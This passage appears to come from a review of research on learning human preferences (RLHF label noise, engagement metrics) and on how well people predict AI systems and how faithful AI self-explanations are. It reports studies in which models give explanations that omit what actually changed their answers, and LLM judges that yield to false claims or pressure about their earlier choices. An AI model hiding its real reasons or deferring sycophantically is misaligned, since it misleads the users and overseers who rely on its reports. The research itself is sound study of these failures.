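If a scores 1.39 more than b, the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β fixed at 1, gives an 80% probability that an annotator prefers a, as in the cake and salad example. In training, the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave it. With a gap of 1.39, the penalty is 0.22 for a label favouring a and 1.61 for one favouring b. Training therefore widens the gap if more than 80% of the labels favour a, and narrows it if fewer do.

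The formula allows for annotators who waver, but RLHF in practice makes a stronger assumption, as Wu points out in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Developers usually collect one label per pair and pool the labels of many annotators. This makes sense only if each label reflects a stable preference, no matter who gives the label or how the developer asks the question.

### Asking the same person twice

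*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people's judgments of chatbot answers stay the same over time. People compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be chance.

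The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a repeat rate of only 68% for a gap of 1.39, as it did for the canteen user who takes cake on a random 80% of days. Inconsistency contradicts the formula only if it depends on something other than the answers, such as the wording of the question.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such effects in two existing collections of ratings. In the first, one annotator rated a chatbot's routine reply to a user's "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second, people rated how harmful requests were. In 17% of the 281 cases where one person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

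Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some labels express no preference, while others express one that the annotator formed on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Averaging a thousand ratings of a greeting that nobody cares about would produce a precise number that reflects no one's values. Their broader estimate of inconsistency is less convincing. They report that 36% of the pairs of similar requests in the harm ratings received scores at least 15 points apart, but in more than half of all the pairs, one request really was more harmful than the other.

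### Explaining an answer one did not choose

Wu applied the choice blindness method to RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers online. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed them one answer on a new page, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. For four pairs per person, 200 in all, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected.

Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 annotators, 39 reported none. Language models sorted each written justification by the answer it fitted, and Wu reviewed the results.

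| Justification after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, an annotator chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a rival answer that confused Lucifer with a planet, and the annotator praised that answer as specific and accurate.

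The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because people in this study made their choices before the answers were swapped, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Someone who missed all four swaps may still have given 20 sound labels. The 69 justifications that fitted the original choice suggest that many people remembered what they had liked and wrote it down without reading the page closely.

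Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, as in the earlier studies of covert detection. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, after objecting to none of their swaps. Wu replies that noticing a swap without objecting has the same effect on training as missing it, because the developer receives only the label, though this matters only when something has already changed the label.

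Such changes do happen. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. The swap trials are good evidence that asking annotators to confirm or justify their recorded choices would catch few errors of this kind. Wu's annotators also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. That figure is more relevant to doubts about the original labels, though the disagreement could partly reflect real differences in taste.

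### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare answers, which is cheaper than paying people. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

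This was an easier test than the human one, because the model's first reply was still in the text it was processing. When that reply contained only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with usable results gave way in a median of 91% of trials. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind today's best, so current rates may differ. But a developer who replaces annotators with a model still has to check whether its judgments depend on how someone asks for them.

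### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 labelled pairs after reversing some of the labels at random. The *reward margin* is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. It halved for a model with 86 million parameters when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion when about 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

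The formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose annotators prefer a to b by four to one. Reversing 22% of their labels at random reduces that majority to two to one, which halves the fitted gap from 1.39 to 0.69. The reward model still ranks a first, so a test that checks only the ranking would not detect the change. However, accuracy is slightly more sensitive than Wu suggests. The smaller model began only about 17 points above guessing, so a 4.5-point drop removed about a quarter of its advantage.

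To test how this affects a chatbot, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had the reward models pick the best. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and vanished at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Yet every reward model's own scores rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks, so the test measured agreement with that model, not with people.

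Wrong labels did more damage when Wu concentrated them on close calls, where the margin between two answers was small. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Annotators are probably least reliable on close calls, but someone with no preference between two answers would get about half of these labels wrong, and Wu reversed all of them.

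### Engagement and what users say they want

A feed that learns from behaviour doesn't need to ask people anything, but it has to interpret what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan show how that interpretation can go wrong even for a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy.

Their user has the same two selves as the guest who eats the snacks, one impulsive and one long-run. After each item, there is a probability q that the long-run self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item is so moreish that the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding. An item is worth v on average while the long-run self is interested and nothing afterwards, and viewing it always costs W, the value of doing something else. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the net benefit to the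 long-run self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula comes from items viewed after the user has had enough. The platform can measure T but not S. With v = 1.6 and W = 1, the platform could raise viewing from five items to eight in two ways.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
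| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the long-run self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so viewing drops from eight items to none. A platform that maximised viewing by making its content more moreish would therefore stop at the point where the user gains nothing. Someone who saw only session lengths could not tell the last two rows apart.

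Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement on Twitter with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, the users then said whether they wanted to see others like it.

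Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a passable guide to what users said they wanted in general, but a bad one for politics. The study could not rule out that some users enjoyed political quarrels but were embarrassed to admit it.

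One drawback of ranking by stated preference is that it can reduce users' exposure to the other political side. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's ratings, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

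Some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Replies hardly matched them, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them.

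According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with a post and then receive more posts like it. They have not tested the loop experimentally, and they have little evidence on replies, which are rare, because they recorded only 961 acts of engagement in total. But a platform that treats an angry reply as a request for similar posts is making an assumption, probably a false one, about the user's planner (the process that turns their preferences into actions).

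### Users who misjudge their own experience

People may also choose badly because they misread how earlier choices turned out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could detect this. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities, and updates its beliefs after each result. The observer sees the choices but not the real results or the user's impressions of them.

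Suppose cake turns out well 60% of the time and salad 20%. A biased customer registers 75% of good lunches as good, and 15% of bad ones. To this customer, cake seems to turn out well 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51% of the time, and salad 27%. An unbiased customer at another canteen, where the true rates are 51% and 27%, would have the same impressions and make each choice with the same probability. The observer therefore cannot tell the two customers apart from their choices alone, however many are recorded.

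The confusion is often harmless, because the better dish still seems better to the biased customer. It becomes serious if the customer registers bad lunches as good more often than they register good lunches as good, because the worse dish then seems better. An observer who also knew how the lunches had turned out could tell the two customers apart, so the proof applies only to observers who see just the choices.

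Biechy and colleagues report a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, in which someone confident that a dish is good tends to register even a bad serving as good. The observer can test for this bias by deliberately making the dish fail several times, because an unbiased customer will stop ordering it while a biased one continues. In simulations, about 16 failures in a row identified the customer's type with 95% accuracy. If the observer could spoil the dish only when the customer chose to order it, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased customers experienced only about 10 failures before they stopped ordering.

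This experiment does not solve the problem in the proof, because the two results concern different biases. Forced failures cannot reveal a fixed bias in someone who never mistakes a bad lunch for a good one, and nobody has yet shown whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. A real service also could not spoil sixteen lunches to test a customer. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit fabricated results and instead show genuine counter-evidence to people who have agreed to a low-stakes test.

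### What better evidence costs

Developers could ask annotators a small share of the questions again, reworded and in a different order. This would identify labels that depend on chance or on how the question was presented. It would not reveal that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, because both would answer consistently.

Deciding what to do with inconsistent labels is harder than finding them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model on only the strong preferences, 291 of 821 judgments. In the harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because they had given lower ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little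 room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the labels left after removing those annotators would train a better reward model.

Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. Developers could then check labels against the stated criteria, but stating them could also distort the labels, as writing down reasons distorted people's ratings of puzzles. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead had a language model propose criteria from people's past choices, such as whether an answer made unwarranted personal assumptions, and fitted a weight to each. This predicted 72.8% of new people's strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. However, the weights describe what influenced people's choices, not whether people would approve of those influences.

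Platforms can also combine reports with behaviour. Milli and colleagues tried ranking tweets by stated preference and breaking ties against hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing users more tweets from their own side. But platforms rarely have such reports, because users have to stop and give them. The platform also needs a rule for when reports and behaviour conflict, and that rule is a normative assumption. The tie-break treats hostility as bad even for users who don't mind it.

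An assistant could also remain uncertain about what a person wants, and avoid assuming that preferences in one setting apply in another. This protects the person from confident mistakes, but requires the assistant to ask more questions and act more cautiously. More choices of the same kind may not reduce the uncertainty, as with the canteen user's lunches, so the assistant needs a rule for acting while unsure.

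### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for such a rule. Preferences can change even when people haven't learned anything. Suppose the canteen serves nothing but cake for a year and a customer comes to like it. The new preference is no better informed than the old one, so an assistant told to satisfy the customer's preferences has no reason to favour either. An assistant that satisfies the customer's current preferences may also gain by changing them.

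One proposal is that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. For a general assistant, these would include admitting uncertainty, leaving hard choices to the person, giving the person's values priority over a passing request, and refusing to harm others. Under this proposal, reward models are still reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

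They also point out that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom whether they would enjoy receiving it. On this reading, the labels are evidence about a shared standard, and the reward model does not have to infer anyone's private wishes. Disagreement between annotators is then a reason to clarify the standard.

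The proposal does not remove the measurement problems. The annotator who scored two versions of the reactor request 100 and 0 was applying a norm about harm, and did so no more reliably than people report their preferences. An assistant also has to learn what each user wants to be able to help them. People disagree about norms too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, which will be slow. They leave open what the result should be.

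An advantage of a norm is that people can read it, argue about it and check whether the system follows it. For example, a norm might require a canteen assistant to order whatever the customer asks for, and to mention it if they usually choose something else. The assistant could do this without knowing what the customer really wants, although some customers would rather not be reminded of what they usually choose.

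## How people predict AI systems, and what AI self-reports add

People who use an AI system need some idea of how it will behave, if only to decide when to rely on it. A customer using a canteen's AI assistant will usually base that idea on a few of its earlier answers and its descriptions of itself.

### Generalising from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments and trained a program to predict when people would revise. For random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

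Some of these revisions were mistaken. Participants who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. Such mistakes can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Users who learn the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get only right answers, but users who see the second do advanced calculus may give it all three kinds of problem equally often, and a third of its answers will be wrong.

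Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. For each question, the score is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimated confidence in it, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest. With α at 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest.

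The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. At that setting, they also depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, not on how many there were. A model that rarely errs could therefore score badly and still do less harm than one that scores well.

People probably mispredict AI systems partly because they judge difficulty by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged a language model this way, although what is hard for a person may be easy for the model. If people do this, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested this by having people bid for the use of an AI tool. Participants used the tool less after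 seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. An exploratory analysis found the expected difference mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, so experience may be changing what users expect.

### How sure the model is, and how sure it sounds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users do not normally see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with how confident people were in the answers after reading the model's explanations. For the three models tested, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59–60% of the time,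 compared with 50% for guessing.

People also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–55% right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot might reasonably have expected better, but that expectation does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

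Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" did help in trials that Steyvers and colleagues selected because the phrase happened to match the probability the model gave its answer.

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chances on 1,140 coding tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Developers can correct a steady overestimate by lowering the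 displayed figure, but this doesn't help when the figure is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Whether explanations mention what changed the answer

Researchers can test an AI's explanation much as psychologists tested the stocking shoppers, by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known test of this kind, which Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used hidden cues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that newer models' written reasoning also leaves out some of what influences them.

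Newer models fall for such cues less often, so the tests catch fewer failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead changed ordinary details of a case. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Its first explanation had not mentioned the victims' sex, the detail that changed its answer. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same two versions of the dilemma.

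To find out how useful explanations are in general, Mayne and colleagues measured how much they help someone predict the system. A predictor sees a case and the system's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar case, first without the system's explanation and then with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real records on topics such as heart disease and staff turnover. The gain was between 11% and 37%. In roughly 5–15% of cases, however, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

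These predictors were language models, and the tasks had two possible answers and a short list of relevant facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations, where explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

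*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well as AI predictors. When the people saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for part of either increase. Even so, a developer who asked these people whether the explanations had helped would have got a far too favourable answer.

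### Asking models for weights that researchers chose

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the human studies of self-knowledge. Co-author Adam Morris had led the studies of people choosing homes and films. The researchers did not have to estimate the true weights behind a language model's choices, because they could set those weights through training.

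Researchers invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models' later choices followed weights that correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Versions without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat cannot explain the result.

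A model could reach a correlation of 0.54 without precise knowledge of the weights. Because the weights run from negative to positive, predicting only whether a character wanted more or less of each attribute, with about 81% accuracy, would give roughly the same score.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, improved by a similar amount.

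The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes without inspecting how it chooses. The untrained versions are a lenient comparison because they had never been given the characters' choices. A stricter control, like the one in Morris's human studies, would give another model the same 50 choices and have it infer the weights.

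### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models notice direct changes to their internal states. A language model processes text as large arrays of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

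A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order mattered because the model could otherwise have worked out the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection, and made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement did not explain the result. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

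Other researchers have since disputed what the successes mean. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detected that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models detect only that a trial is odd. They added trials in which they didn't change the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these trials as injections too. The models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only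 Anthropic has access to their activations.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from examining models' internals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injected patterns in the open model Gemma 3 27B to two sets of features. One produces "no" by default, and the other responds to these patterns and suppresses the first. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate parts of the model. Before post-training, the model reported a pattern about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, the ability to distinguish these cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

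The researchers also removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, which raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64% and its rate of false claims from 0% to 7%. So a low detection rate may partly reflect a trained reluctance to report, as with the people who noticed a swapped photograph but said nothing.

These findings are compatible, because a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance could produce Lindsey's results and also react to a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number grew too large could pass the original test. The experiments are good evidence that some models can report an internal disturbance that nobody could detect from the text, but poor evidence that a model can explain why it gave an ordinary answer.

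### Comparing a model with an outsider

Critics argued in August 2026 that tests of AI introspection also need an observer control. If a model correctly predicts 70% of its own choices, but a stranger who has read its past answers predicts them equally well, the model has shown no special self-knowledge.

The argument holds for self-prediction and explanations, but it applies less to injection experiments. Before the model replies, an observer who sees only the text cannot tell an injected trial from an ordinary one, so a model that has any success in detecting injections already does better than the observer. Several other studies have included such a control, with mixed results.

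Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from records of what it had done. The first model predicted itself better. It may have worked out its answer and then described it, which would not require knowing why it would give that answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that two models can differ in ways unrelated to introspection, so it compares each model with a near-identical one. It asks models to judge sentences and checks the judgments against the probabilities they assign to those sentences. The models' judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

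In another test, a model writes a sentence and then reports its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is. A model can sometimes report this correctly, which looks like introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had other models guess the setting from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the self-reports followed the style of the sentence, so a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting.

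Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments where models learn to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

Mayne and colleagues did find that a model's own explanation improved prediction more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

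| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every model family's explanations of its own answers were better than outsiders' explanations, but the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations were therefore useful mostly because they plausibly accounted for why anyone would give that answer, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued about people.

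### Testing an explanation on new cases

For someone deciding when to use a system, the best test of an explanation is whether it helps them predict what the system will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a case and the explanation, then predicts the system's answer, which the explanation may give away. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the answer, then predicts the system's answer to an altered case, so they have to apply the explanation to something new.

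Suppose a canteen wants to know whether customers should see its assistant's reasons for recommending dishes. It could run the second version as follows:

1. Collect real recommendations, with the assistant's explanations.
2. Alter one or two details of each case, such as the price or the customer's allergies, and record what the assistant recommends. Include enough cases where the recommendation changes that people cannot do well by always predicting the same dish. Run each case several times, since nobody can fully predict an assistant that contradicts itself.
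3. Randomly assign people to see no explanation, the assistant's own explanation, or one by an outsider who saw only the case and the recommendation.
4. Ask everyone what the assistant will recommend, not what it should recommend, and how sure they are.
5. Compare the groups' accuracy and confidence, and count the explanations that misled most of their readers.

If people predict correctly 60% of the time without an explanation, 68% with the outsider's and 70% with the assistant's own, the explanations remove 20% and 25% of the errors, respectively. The canteen should show the assistant's explanations, though only two of the ten percentage points they add depend on the assistant having written them.

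The canteen would need about 9,000 independent predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one in Hong and Roth's study, from 61.4% to 63.4%. It would need only about 350 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

An explanation can pass this test without describing how the system reached its answer. This matters to an auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour, though it may not matter to a customer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and that they tested models with no clear incentive to mislead. An auditor would have to include new cases where a misleading explanation would do the most harm.
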